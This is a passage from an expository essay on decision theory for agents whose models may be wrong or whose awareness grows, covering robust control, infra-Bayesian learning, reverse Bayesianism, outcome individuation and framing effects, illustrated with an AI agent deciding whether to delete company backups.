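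Suppose the storage agent has two structured models. The chance of needing the data is 0.05% under model A and 0.1% under model B.

| Value of deleting | Model A | Model B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 7.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Score with θ = 400 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

An agent that assumes one of the models is right, but doesn't know which, uses the first row and deletes the backups because 7 is more than 5. An agent that fears both models are wrong uses the second row and moves the backups. The max-min rule is therefore the special case in which the agent does not fear misspecification, although it looks like the most cautious rule available.

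Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive their rule from axioms about two rankings of acts. The first ranks one act above another only if it is better under every structured model after the agent has hedged. The second covers every pair of acts, because the agent must eventually choose. An axiom called caution links the two rankings. It requires the agent to choose a certain result over an uncertain act unless the first ranking places the uncertain act higher. Here, deleting is better under only one of the two models, so the agent moves the backups.

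Without that axiom, the agent can be less strict, for example by averaging the hedged scores. With equal weights on the two models, deleting scores 4.7, so the agent still moves the backups. With a weight of three quarters on model A, deleting scores 5.2, so the agent deletes them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading each weight as the probability that its model is the best approximation. It can't be the probability that the model is true, because the agent thinks both models may be false.

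### Letting the evidence set the amount of doubt

Lanzani's agent becomes more or less cautious depending on how well its models have explained the past. It compares the best of its structured models with the best model in a much wider class, and takes the logarithm of how much more probable the wider class's winner made the data. Dividing this by the number of observations gives the average misfit. The agent then sets:

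θ = c ÷ average misfit

Here c is a positive constant. If one of the structured models is true, the average misfit shrinks towards zero, θ grows without limit, and the agent ends up maximising expected utility. If all of them are wrong, some misfit remains and the agent stays somewhat cautious. In Lanzani's coin example, the misfit settles at about 0.081 per toss. If c is less than 0.2, this misfit makes the bettor stop betting on tails and stay out.

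Lanzani proved that, for a broad class of problems, some value of c gives an agent two desirable properties. Even if its models are wrong, its average payoff will be at least about as high as the best it could guarantee whatever happened. If one of its models is very nearly right, it will do almost as well as if it had known the truth. Agents that react much more or much less strongly to misfit lack at least one of these properties in some problems. An agent that reacts too weakly can end up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, like the taxpayer, while one that reacts too strongly can end up preparing for the worst result that its models do not rule out.

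Lanzani's agent may also cycle between policies. A central bank might follow a conservative policy whose effects its models explain well. As its confidence in the models rises, it tries a more aggressive policy. The models then fail, and it returns to the conservative one. Lanzani connects this with cycles economists have observed in monetary policy. The theory also predicts that people who misunderstand a tax schedule will rely on their misunderstanding less than they would if they fully trusted it. Lanzani cites a study in which about 40% of people believed in a simplified, flat schedule but fewer acted on it.

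### Agents smaller than their world

An AI agent has a particular reason to expect misspecification: it cannot hold a complete description of a world that contains itself, along with people and other programs at least as complicated as it is. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning and choice for agents in this position. A hypothesis in this theory can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so the agent can specify the regularities it understands and leave everything else open.

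In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind for simple problems. The agent averages over possibilities when it has grounds for assigning them probabilities, and otherwise uses the worst case.

Learning is the difficult part, because an agent that recalculates the worst case after each observation may abandon a good plan. In an invented example, a message arrives with probability 1/2, and the agent then chooses between acts X and Y. It has two models and no grounds for assigning them probabilities.

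| Model | Value if no message arrives | Value of X after a message | Value of Y after a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Second | 20 | 2 | 6 |

Before the message arrives, planning to do X is worth 5 under the first model and 11 under the second, so its worst case is 5. Planning to do Y is worth 3 or 13, so its worst case is 3, and the agent plans to do X. Once the message arrives, an agent that forgets the other branch finds a worst case of 2 for X and 6 for Y, and switches to Y. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of what the branch that did not happen added to the expected value under each model, which is half of 0 under the first and half of 20 under the second. It therefore still compares 5 with 3 and does X as planned.

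Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a choice between two levers. One paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent had to find out which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of costing 1,000. They compared the agent with a Bayesian one that always chose the lever with the higher expected payoff. Regret is how much lower an agent's expected payoff is than that of the best possible policy.

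| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in the dangerous worlds as a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations, without having to know how common such worlds were. This is encouraging but does not test misspecification in the strict sense, because both agents had the risky world among their hypotheses. The Bayesian agent that failed had given it too low a probability. Aryal and colleagues' program also handles only problems with a few possible results and no lasting changes of state, so it cannot yet run a storage agent.

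### The price of caution

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is equivalent to pulling the worse lever 99 times, compared with once for the Bayesian agent. An agent that prepares for the worst will miss many good opportunities and may never become less cautious. Aryal and colleagues describe another test in which one lever gives a reward between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%. The agent always pulls the second, even if the first keeps giving more rewards, because an adversary might be making the first look attractive. This is sensible if there is an adversary, but on an ordinary machine the agent would miss rewards.

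Binmore's *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016) argues against this degree of pessimism. When an agent has only an upper and a lower probability for an event, Binmore thinks it should weight them equally. This does not necessarily make an agent bolder. In the earlier auditor example, equal weights on the bounds of 0.2% and 100% give 50.1%, and the storage agent would refuse almost every deletion.

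Lanzani's answer is better, because it lets the agent become less cautious if its models keep working. However, the proof assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. This assumption excludes many problems in which the agent learns about an act only by trying it, unless the agent is patient enough to experiment. An agent also becomes cautious only after a record of failures, and the storage agent may have none until it deletes something that matters.

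A different weakness of Hansen and Sargent's rule is that θ seems arbitrary. The agent's choice depends on whether θ is above or below 524, and the formula provides no basis for choosing a value on either side. θ also has the same units as utility, so a developer who switched from measuring utility in thousands of dollars to dollars would have to multiply θ by 1,000 to keep the agent's behaviour the same.

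One reply is to judge θ by the alternatives it makes the agent take seriously. At a θ of 200, the agent evaluates deletion as though there were a 12.9% chance of needing the data. Suppose the company has already deleted 100 similar sets of backups and never needed any of them. If the chance were 12.9% each time, the probability of that record would be about one in a million, so this θ is too cautious. If the company has deleted only ten sets, the probability of never needing any would be 25%, so the record does not rule out a 12.9% chance. A developer can use such records to argue for or against a value of θ, but the sets have to be similar, and somebody still has to decide how improbable a record must be to reject a value. Developers face the same choice with c in Lanzani's rule, since no single value works for every problem.

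### Outcomes that are not on the list

All these rules change the probabilities of states that the agent has already listed. If the storage agent's model gives "somebody needs the data" a probability of zero, Hansen and Sargent's rule multiplies that zero by exp(992 ÷ θ) and still gets zero, so deleting the backups scores 8 however small θ is.

Most of the theories exclude this case by assumption. Esponda and Pouzo require at least one of the agent's models to give a positive probability to everything that can happen, and show that an equilibrium may not exist otherwise. Bervoets and colleagues assume that an agent never observes anything that all its models called impossible. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' theory, the penalty for such an event is infinite. They point out that dropping one of their axioms would allow a finite penalty. The agent could then guard against a state that its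 models had ruled out, but only if the state was on its list, with a utility for each act.

The agent could add a state called "something I haven't thought of", but it would then need to estimate how bad that state would be. If it gives the state a probability of 0.1% and thinks that only deletion is exposed to it, deleting remains the better act unless the unknown loss exceeds $3 million. The agent has no experience to base an estimate of that loss on. If it assumes instead that the unknown event would be equally bad whichever act it chose, both expected utilities fall by the same amount and its choice does not change. To choose well, it has to know that deletion leaves the company more exposed to surprises than moving does, for instance because nobody can undo a deletion.

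## The view that a frame should grow as the agent learns

An agent cannot give a sensible probability or utility to something it has never thought of. According to a fifth view, it should therefore treat every frame as provisional, and its rationality lies in how it extends the frame when it encounters something new. In *Large Worlds*, Huttegger (2017) illustrates this situation with an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price, in which a person newly arrived in the world watches the sun set and has no idea whether it will return.

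In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (1989) treats each analysis of a decision as an argument that a fuller analysis can defeat. For example, someone wants to rent an Alfa and thinks there is a 40% chance that their department will pay. Renting it is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 3.4, while a cheaper car is worth 2. If the renter also considers how the department's chairman will react, the two figures fall to 8 and −4 and the Alfa's expected value falls to 0.8, so the cheaper car is better. Savage wanted a small world that would give the right answer from the start, but Loui proposes "enlarging worlds over time" and accepts that an agent will sometimes act before it reaches the argument that would have changed its mind.

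### Refinement and expansion

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who is certain that tonight's film is in French or German, and is a thriller or a comedy. That makes four possibilities. If the filmgoer realises that the dialogue may be easy or hard to follow, each possibility splits in two. This is a refinement. If the filmgoer realises instead that the film could be a drama, the list gains two new possibilities, a French drama and a German drama. This is an expansion. Before an expansion, the agent was certain of something without justification, in this case that the film was a thriller or a comedy.

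Discovering an outcome adds new states to the list, whereas discovering an act splits the existing ones. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) define a state by the outcome that each act would have, so two acts and two outcomes give 2 × 2 = 4 states. Adding a third outcome gives 3 × 3 = 9 states, five of them new. Adding a third act instead gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, because each of the original four states splits in two according to what the new act would do.

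An agent may also know of an act and an outcome but think the act can't lead to the outcome. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They did not know that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. Ordinary Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero, so these doctors needed another rule to learn of the link.

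### Reverse Bayesianism

When evidence rules out some possibilities, Bayes' rule leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Reverse Bayesianism applies the same principle when possibilities join the list. For any old possibilities A and B with positive probabilities:

P_new(A) ÷ P_new(B) = P_old(A) ÷ P_old(B)

If the new possibilities receive a total probability of m, each old probability is multiplied by 1 − m.

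The storage agent described earlier had thought only of a lawsuit and then learned about auditors. Suppose it puts the chance of an audit without a lawsuit at 0.2%.

| State | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the data | 99.8% | 99.6004% |
| A lawsuit | 0.2% | 0.1996% |
| An audit but no lawsuit | Not considered | 0.2% |

The odds of the first state against the second are still 499 to 1. Deleting the backups was worth $6,000 but is now worth about $4,000, so the agent moves them instead, which is worth $5,000.

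Karni and Vierø derive the rule from a condition on preferences. If two acts have the same outcome in every new state, the agent must rank them as it did before. Suppose one bet pays $1 if nobody needs the data, another pays $499 if there is a lawsuit, and the agent used to value them equally. Neither bet pays anything in the new state, where there is only an audit, so the agent must still value them equally, which keeps the odds at 499 to 1.

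The condition does not determine m. In this example, the agent should delete the backups if the chance of an audit without a lawsuit is below about 0.1%, and move them if it is above. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply an agent's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the agent still needs a value for m. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, narrow the choice of m with a further assumption. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the theory by allowing a discovery to rule out some of the old states.

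### When outcomes change as well as states

Karni and Vierø keep the utilities of old outcomes fixed. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, lets the agent revise utilities too, and allows both states and outcomes to become finer or more complete. Dietrich proves that six axioms modelled on Savage's hold exactly when the agent maximises expected utility in every frame and follows three rules as its frame changes:

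- Outcomes that stay on the list keep their utilities up to a change of scale, so that new utility = a × old utility + b, with a above zero.
- Events that stay on the list keep their relative probabilities, as in reverse Bayesianism.
- Enough events keep exactly the same probability in every frame that can express them. Tosses of a fair coin would do, since a long enough series divides the possibilities into events as improbable as you like.

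If the frame never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

Dietrich's utility rule excludes some natural ways of scoring outcomes. Suppose an agent scores a small, a medium and a large saving by rank, as 1, 2 and 3, so it is indifferent between a medium saving and an even chance of a small or a large one. If it discovers an outcome that ranks between small and medium, the three scores become 1, 3 and 4. The agent now prefers the medium saving, which scores 3, to the gamble, which has an expected score of 2.5. Dietrich's rule forbids this change in preference, since the agent has learned nothing about any of the three savings.

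Dietrich's rules apply only to descriptions that survive, and a state that the agent splits does not survive. In Dietrich's example, someone thinks a war between two countries is likely, then considers separately whether each country would attack the other and finds both attacks unlikely. Dietrich's rules permit this. Karni and Vierø's theory does not, because it requires the probabilities of the parts to add up to that of the original state. The agent described earlier raised its estimate of the chance of needing the data from 0.2% to 0.4% merely by listing three reasons for needing it. That change obeyed Dietrich's probability rule but broke Karni and Vierø's. Dietrich's theorem therefore fits more of what people do, but gives an agent less protection against being swayed by how many reasons it lists.

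### When a new possibility is evidence about the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. For example, nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of special relativity. When Einstein proposed it, physicists had reason to change their relative confidence in hypotheses they already knew, such as that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

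Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose the filmgoer thinks a thriller and a comedy equally likely, then realises that the difficulty of the dialogue matters. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, so the filmgoer puts the chance of easy dialogue at 80%. If, to use invented figures, 70% of films with easy dialogue and 30% of films with hard dialogue are thrillers, the chance of a thriller rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%.

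A defender of the rule might object that the filmgoer already knew about the owner's tastes and should have drawn this conclusion earlier. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer lacked the idea that connects those tastes to the genre. A defender could also say that the old hypotheses change meaning when the frame grows, so the rule never applied to them. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, and it would mean that the rule rarely applies.

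A better defence divides the change into two steps. The agent first extends its frame by reverse Bayesianism, then learns something in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a formal model of this kind. Steele and Stefánsson reject the division because nothing seems to prompt the second step, but one of their examples suggests a prompt. You see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone points out that the two of them might be planning your surprise party.

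Suppose before the visit you thought there was a 1% chance of an affair and a 99% chance of friendship. You would give such a secret visit a 50% chance if they were having an affair and a 0.1% chance if they were only friends. The visit makes the odds about 5 to 1 in favour of an affair. Once you think of parties, you raise the 0.1% to 1%, and the same visit leaves the odds about 2 to 1 against. You kept your original odds of 1 to 99 and reinterpreted the old evidence. An agent can do this only if it remembers its evidence as well as its conclusions.

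Even so, the form of the problem does not always determine the right answer. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) compares two cases:

- You hear singing in the shower of a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You think each equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.
- Someone is about to toss a fair coin. You assume that the tails side shows a lion, then learn that some coins of this kind show Stonehenge instead.

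In both cases, you started with two equally likely possibilities and discovered another way for one of them to be true. In the flat, you would naturally keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, so the chance that a tenant is singing rises above 50%. With the coin, heads should stay at 50%, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the other 50%. A rule based only on which possibilities exclude one another treats both cases alike. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds that a theory must first explain how the agent's set of possibilities changes, and only then how its probabilities extend to the new set.

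What the storage agent should conclude depends largely on how it learned about audits. If a colleague mentioned them in passing, it has little reason to change the odds of a lawsuit. A letter from an auditor might mean that the company is in trouble, which would make a lawsuit more likely. A supplier who sells backup storage has a motive for mentioning audits. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the worry that somebody may reveal a possibility for strategic reasons. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that is slightly unsure of its original probabilities and may replace them altogether after a discovery.

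### Agents that search for new acts

The theories so far describe what an agent should do after a discovery. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, ask whether an agent can learn to act well when it starts out unaware of some of its options. They add an "explore" action to a Markov decision process, and each time the agent takes it, the agent may discover a new act. A storage agent that knew only how to keep or delete backups might explore by reading the cloud provider's manual and find that it could also move them.

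The answer depends on D(1,t), the probability that the agent discovers an act on attempt t, given that there is one to discover and the earlier attempts found nothing. The probability of missing it on every one of T attempts is:

(1 − D(1,1)) × (1 − D(1,2)) × … × (1 − D(1,T))

If D(1,t) is 1/(t + 1), this product is 1/(T + 1), which shrinks towards zero, so an agent that keeps exploring is bound to find the act eventually. If D(1,t) is 1/(t + 1)², the product never falls below one half, and the agent may explore forever without finding the act. In general, the agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible if the values of D(1,t) add up to infinity. If their sum is finite and no single attempt is sure to succeed, there is some chance that the agent never finds the act it needs.

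The same probabilities determine how long learning takes. An agent needs 135 attempts to reduce its chance of missing an act to one in 1,000 if each attempt has a 5% chance of finding it, but 999 if the chance on attempt t is 1/(t + 1). *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the framework to robots, which may begin unaware of most of their useful actions. In practice, an agent may not know D(1,t), and a long run of failures could mean that nothing is left to find or that the search is poor.

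Advice can shorten the search. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, describe an agent that learns the best behaviour with an expert's help, even if it starts out unaware of factors critical to success. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) tests related agents on ten problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and so more than two million possible situations. An agent starts out aware of only some of these variables and learns from 3,000 pieces of evidence, some from its own trials and some from an expert's messages. The expert also volunteers advice, at times that depend on how much bad behaviour it will tolerate. This approach works if early mistakes do little harm, which might not be true for the storage agent.

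### Language-model agents that revise their beliefs

A language model's training text describes far more possibilities than any of these programs could list, but the model may still be wrong about the environment it is working in. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) lets an agent correct such errors without retraining the model. The agent predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with the result. If they differ, or if something unknown would affect its next decision, it proposes a hypothesis of the form "under condition C, action A has result Y". It then tests the hypothesis by waiting for relevant evidence or running an experiment.

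A hypothesis becomes a rule that can guide decisions only after it has passed tests on separate occasions. If the rule later fails, the agent narrows it, suspends it or stops using it. In one household task, the agent had to cool a mug. A version of EvoBelief that could not use learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and never recovered. The full EvoBelief had already learned from tasks with bread and lettuce that it must first stand at the open fridge, and it finished in ten decisions.

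Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with that fixed version and with WorldEvolver, an earlier system that also updates its knowledge when predictions fail but tests new knowledge less strictly. The table shows success rates for agents without a separate memory of past actions.

| Benchmark and model | Fixed beliefs | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks), Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 35.1% | 66.4% |
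| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 44.8% | 61.9% | 76.1% |
| ScienceWorld (simple science), Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7% | 52.2% | 64.4% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 65.6% | 71.1% |

With a memory of past actions, WorldEvolver came closer, at 72.4% against 76.9% on ALFWorld with GPT-5.4.

They also tested whether the agent could abandon a rule that had stopped working. In a grid of rooms, a blue key opened a door for 20 episodes, after which only a green key worked, and nobody told the agent. In one version of the task, the agent also had to discover that the door needed a second push. There, EvoBelief succeeded in 78% of episodes before the switch and 82% after it, while the fixed version succeeded in 2% before the switch and none after it. Without experiments, EvoBelief did no better than the fixed version. In a simulated reactor laboratory, where the agent had to work out a numerical law from its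 own measurements, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 ordinary tasks and 7 of 12 hard ones, while the other systems completed none.

These are strong results for an agent that can try again. The storage agent may get only one try, so before acting it would have to notice an unanswered question and run a safe test, such as checking who had opened the files. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with costly or irreversible effects would need risk limits or human approval.

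### Weighing what is not on the list

An agent that has repeatedly had to extend its frame should expect to do so again. The economist George Shackle raised an early form of this problem. Svetlova and van Elst (2012) explain in *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* that Shackle considered ordinary probability problematic whenever the list of possibilities might be incomplete. If someone adds a sixth hypothesis to a list of five, the probabilities of the first five have to fall. Reverse Bayesianism specifies how they fall, but only after somebody has thought of the sixth.

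A catch-all state, such as "something I haven't thought of", lets the agent represent that expectation in advance. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all is always coherent, because defining it as everything not on the list would seem to require a grasp of everything there is. They concede that people have beliefs about vague propositions, but deny that rationality requires a catch-all in every frame.

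Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, attach the catch-all to outcomes. In their example, an agent chooses between two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or have an effect nobody has thought of, called x. This gives nine states, five of which involve x. The agent assigns a probability to discovering something new and a utility to x, and that utility may reflect fear or excitement. They restrict the agent's bets because nobody could deliver an unknown outcome in a state where nothing unknown happens.

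The utility of x can decide the storage agent's choice. Suppose deleting the backups is worth $6,000 and moving them $5,000 if nothing unforeseen happens, and the chance of x is 0.5% if the agent deletes and 0.1% if it moves. If x costs L dollars, the values are:

Delete: 0.995 × $6,000 − 0.005 × L = $5,970 − 0.005 × L

Move: 0.999 × $5,000 − 0.001 × L = $4,995 − 0.001 × L

Deleting is better if L is below $243,750, and moving is better if L is above it. The agent can't use Karni and Vierø's theory to decide between them, because the theory derives the utility of x from the agent's preferences, which an agent still working out what to prefer doesn't yet have.

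Experience helps an agent estimate the probability of a surprise more than its utility. If the agent keeps a record of past deletions, it can count how many led to something it hadn't listed. Average cost is much harder to estimate, because one rare disaster can outweigh all the other surprises. If nine surprises each cost $1,000, the agent would set L at $1,000 and delete the backups. If a tenth cost $5 million, the average would rise to $500,900 and the agent would move them instead.

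The meaning of the catch-all also changes as the agent learns. Once audits are on the list, "something I haven't thought of" no longer includes them, so the harm from past surprises may be a poor guide to the harm from those that remain. Karni and Vierø allow an agent's sense of its own ignorance to shrink or grow after a discovery. For example, mapping a new region left explorers with less of the Earth to find, while discovering the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had known to ask.

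An agent can sometimes choose without settling on a value for L. If it moves the backups now, it can still delete them once it has had time to learn why someone might want them, whereas deleting them now would keep it from acting on anything it later learns about their value. An agent that expects its frame to grow therefore has a reason to give something up for an act it can revise, though how much it should give up depends on what it expects to discover.

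## When a different description is a different outcome

An agent that moves one set of backups on Monday and deletes an identical set on Tuesday may be right both times, even though its choices seem inconsistent. If the company settled a lawsuit on Monday night, deleting leads to a different outcome on Tuesday. To judge whether two choices are inconsistent, we must first decide which of their outcomes are the same. Philosophers call this the problem of outcome individuation, and the five views disagree about how to solve it. Savage's view requires outcomes to keep the same value wherever they appear, while the constructive view allows whatever outcomes make sense of the agent's choices.

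### Redescribing the Allais choices

Savage tested his own answers to Allais's two choices by imagining a lottery with a hundred tickets. With the prizes used earlier, which are twice the size of his, it looks like this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
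| D | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C the same as D, so only the first eleven tickets matter. On those, A pays the same as D, and B the same as C. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer D to C. Savage first chose A and C, as many people do. After working through the table, he switched from C to D and thought he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man who adds a $93.85 radio to a car costing $2,134.56 because the difference seems trifling, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

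The defenders' reply mentioned earlier is in effect that the table uses one word for two outcomes. If ticket 1 comes up, someone who chose B has refused a sure million, unlike someone who chose C. If that makes their results different, B and C no longer match on the first eleven tickets, and Savage's argument fails.

Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of v. Let winning nothing after refusing a sure million have a utility of −r. Then:

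EU(A) = 1

EU(B) = 0.89 + 0.1 × v − 0.01 × r

EU(C) = 0.1 × v

EU(D) = 0.11

C beats D if v is above 1.1, and A beats B if r is above 10 × v − 11. If r is 0, the second condition requires v to be below 1.1, which contradicts the first. If v is above 1.1 and r is large enough, both conditions hold, and a person with the usual preferences maximises expected utility. At v = 1.2, r must be above 1, which means the disappointment is worse than a million dollars is good. At v = 2, r must be above 9.

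### How redescription can empty the theory

Savage imagined a flier who risks his life on a stunt, apparently for nothing. If the flier needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, the theory can explain the stunt as advertising. If he needs to prove his courage to himself, the theory can still explain it, but less convincingly. Savage thought some such reinterpretations were acceptable and others so strained that they turned the theory into a tautology, and he knew of no firm rule for telling them apart. He pointed out that physicists had kept the law of conservation of energy true partly by defining new sorts of energy.

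Savage himself was willing to split outcomes. A person might prefer army rations at every meal to caviar at every meal, and still like a lottery that offered a one-in-ten chance of caviar at each meal. Savage did not count this as a violation, because a year of rations with occasional caviar is a different outcome from a year of either food alone.

Redescribing outcomes can make even circular preferences consistent, as in an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because climbing frightens him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. The circle disappears if "home, having refused Rome" and "home, having refused mountaineering" are different outcomes. Maurice's ranking, from best to worst, is then home having refused Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and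 home having refused mountaineering.

Anyone can do the same to any set of choices by labeling each option with whatever the agent refused in order to take it. No outcome then appears in two different choices, so no two choices can conflict. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines attempts to protect requirements such as transitivity in this way, and notes Broome's warning that they can make the requirements vacuous.

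Splitting outcomes also adds to the impossible acts that Savage's framework requires an agent to rank. One example is a bet that pays "nothing, after refusing a sure million" when nobody had offered a million.

### Splitting only for a good reason

Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then depends on whether cowardice is a good reason to avoid staying at home. If it is, his preferences are consistent. If turning down a climbing trip is not cowardly, or if that sort of cowardice doesn't matter, staying at home counts as a single outcome and his preferences are circular.

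This keeps the theory from becoming empty, but it requires someone to judge which preferences are reasonable. Many decision theorists had hoped to avoid that by criticising only inconsistency, not an agent's goals. Broome thought this hope was mistaken, because a consistency requirement rules nothing out until someone has decided which differences make two outcomes distinct.

The rule is easier to apply to an AI agent than to Maurice, because the agent works for someone who can say what counts. A company can tell its storage agent that two sets of backups differ in a relevant way if their customers live in different countries, but not if only the folder names differ. The rule also limits how an agent can justify its choices. Disappointment harms a person who refuses a million dollars and wins nothing, but an agent that made the Allais choices with a company's money would need some evidence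 that the company minded that disappointment too.

### Splitting wherever the agent cares

A more permissive rule lets the agent determine which details matter. In one version, mentioned by Thoma and Weisberg, a decision problem should include any detail that might change the agent's decision. Buchak's risk-weighted utility, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, requires descriptions at least this detailed.

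On this rule, the Allais defence succeeds if the person does mind winning nothing more after refusing a sure million. But if the only evidence for this is that the person chose A and C, the explanation is circular. It becomes testable if r must stay the same across choices. For someone with v = 2 and r = 10, B is worth 0.99 and A is worth 1. If B's chance of paying nothing is halved to 0.5% and its chance of paying $1 million rises to 89.5%, the new gamble is worth 0.895 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.045, so this person should take it over the sure million. If they refuse, a defender has to increase r, and a defender who needs a different r for every gamble faces the problem that worried Savage.

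Kahneman and Tversky eventually also let the decision-maker judge whether two descriptions were equivalent. They expected people who had shown a framing effect to want to give consistent answers once they saw both descriptions. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that Kahneman and Tversky supported this only with anecdotes, and that the data are mixed. In two experiments by Deborah Frisch (1993), between 31% and 53% of the people who answered the two versions of the disease problem differently did not think the versions called for the same answer.

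McKenzie and colleagues also asked people to rate how lean some ground beef was, once when it was labelled "85% lean" and once when it was labelled "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. When they saw the labels side by side and could revise their answers, only 15% of all participants did. Another 2% did so after reading one argument for consistency and one against it. If an agent makes an error only when it would change its answer on reflection, many of these people made no error. The evidence is fairly weak, though, since people may defend an answer simply because they have already given it.

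### Preferring the same outcome under one description

Broome's rule and the permissive rule both rely on some fact that distinguishes the outcomes. *Against extensionality* (Bermúdez, 2022) defends the bolder position that two descriptions of one outcome can deserve different responses even when the agent knows that they describe the same thing. It uses the story of Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

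Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and argues that they can be rational when a situation is too complex for a single value to cover. On this account, people always choose between outcomes seen in a certain way, rather than between bare outcomes. Bermúdez does not extend this defence to typical laboratory framing effects, in which people usually fail to notice that the descriptions are of the same outcome.

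The account describes Agamemnon's conflict well, but he can't use it to decide whether to sail. The quasi-cycle disappears if he can combine the descriptions into one outcome, "obeying Artemis by killing my daughter", and compare that with abandoning the war. If he can't, it is not clear that he prefers either act, and a simpler explanation is that his values do not rank them.

The psychologists Sher and McKenzie take this second approach in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, a reply to Bermúdez. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate it with someone who thinks one feature of a product matters between two and three times as much as another. This person should prefer a product that scores 5 on both features to one that scores 4 on the more important feature and 6 on the other, because the point lost matters more than the point gained. But their values don't determine whether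 they should prefer the first product to one that scores 4 and 7.5. If they choose differently between these two products when the description changes, neither choice is worse by their own standards.

Such choices may still do harm in combination, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and then between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most took the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way.

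Incomplete preferences also don't justify deleting the backups in the storage agent's original problem. Moving them clearly serves the company's interests better, so deleting them is a mistake under either description.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

A less philosophical defence of many framing effects is that the speaker's choice of description may be evidence. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Logically equivalent descriptions can fail this condition. For example, "10% die" and "90% survive" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but a doctor might say one in circumstances where they would not say the other, so a listener may learn something from which one the doctor chose.

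Suppose a doctor describes a treatment as "10% die" in 60% of cases when it is worse than the usual treatment, and in 20% of cases when it is better. Otherwise the doctor says "90% survive". A patient who initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely should update as follows:

P(worse, given "10% die") = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

P(worse, given "90% survive") = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8) = 33%

The patient has good reason to be warier after hearing "10% die".

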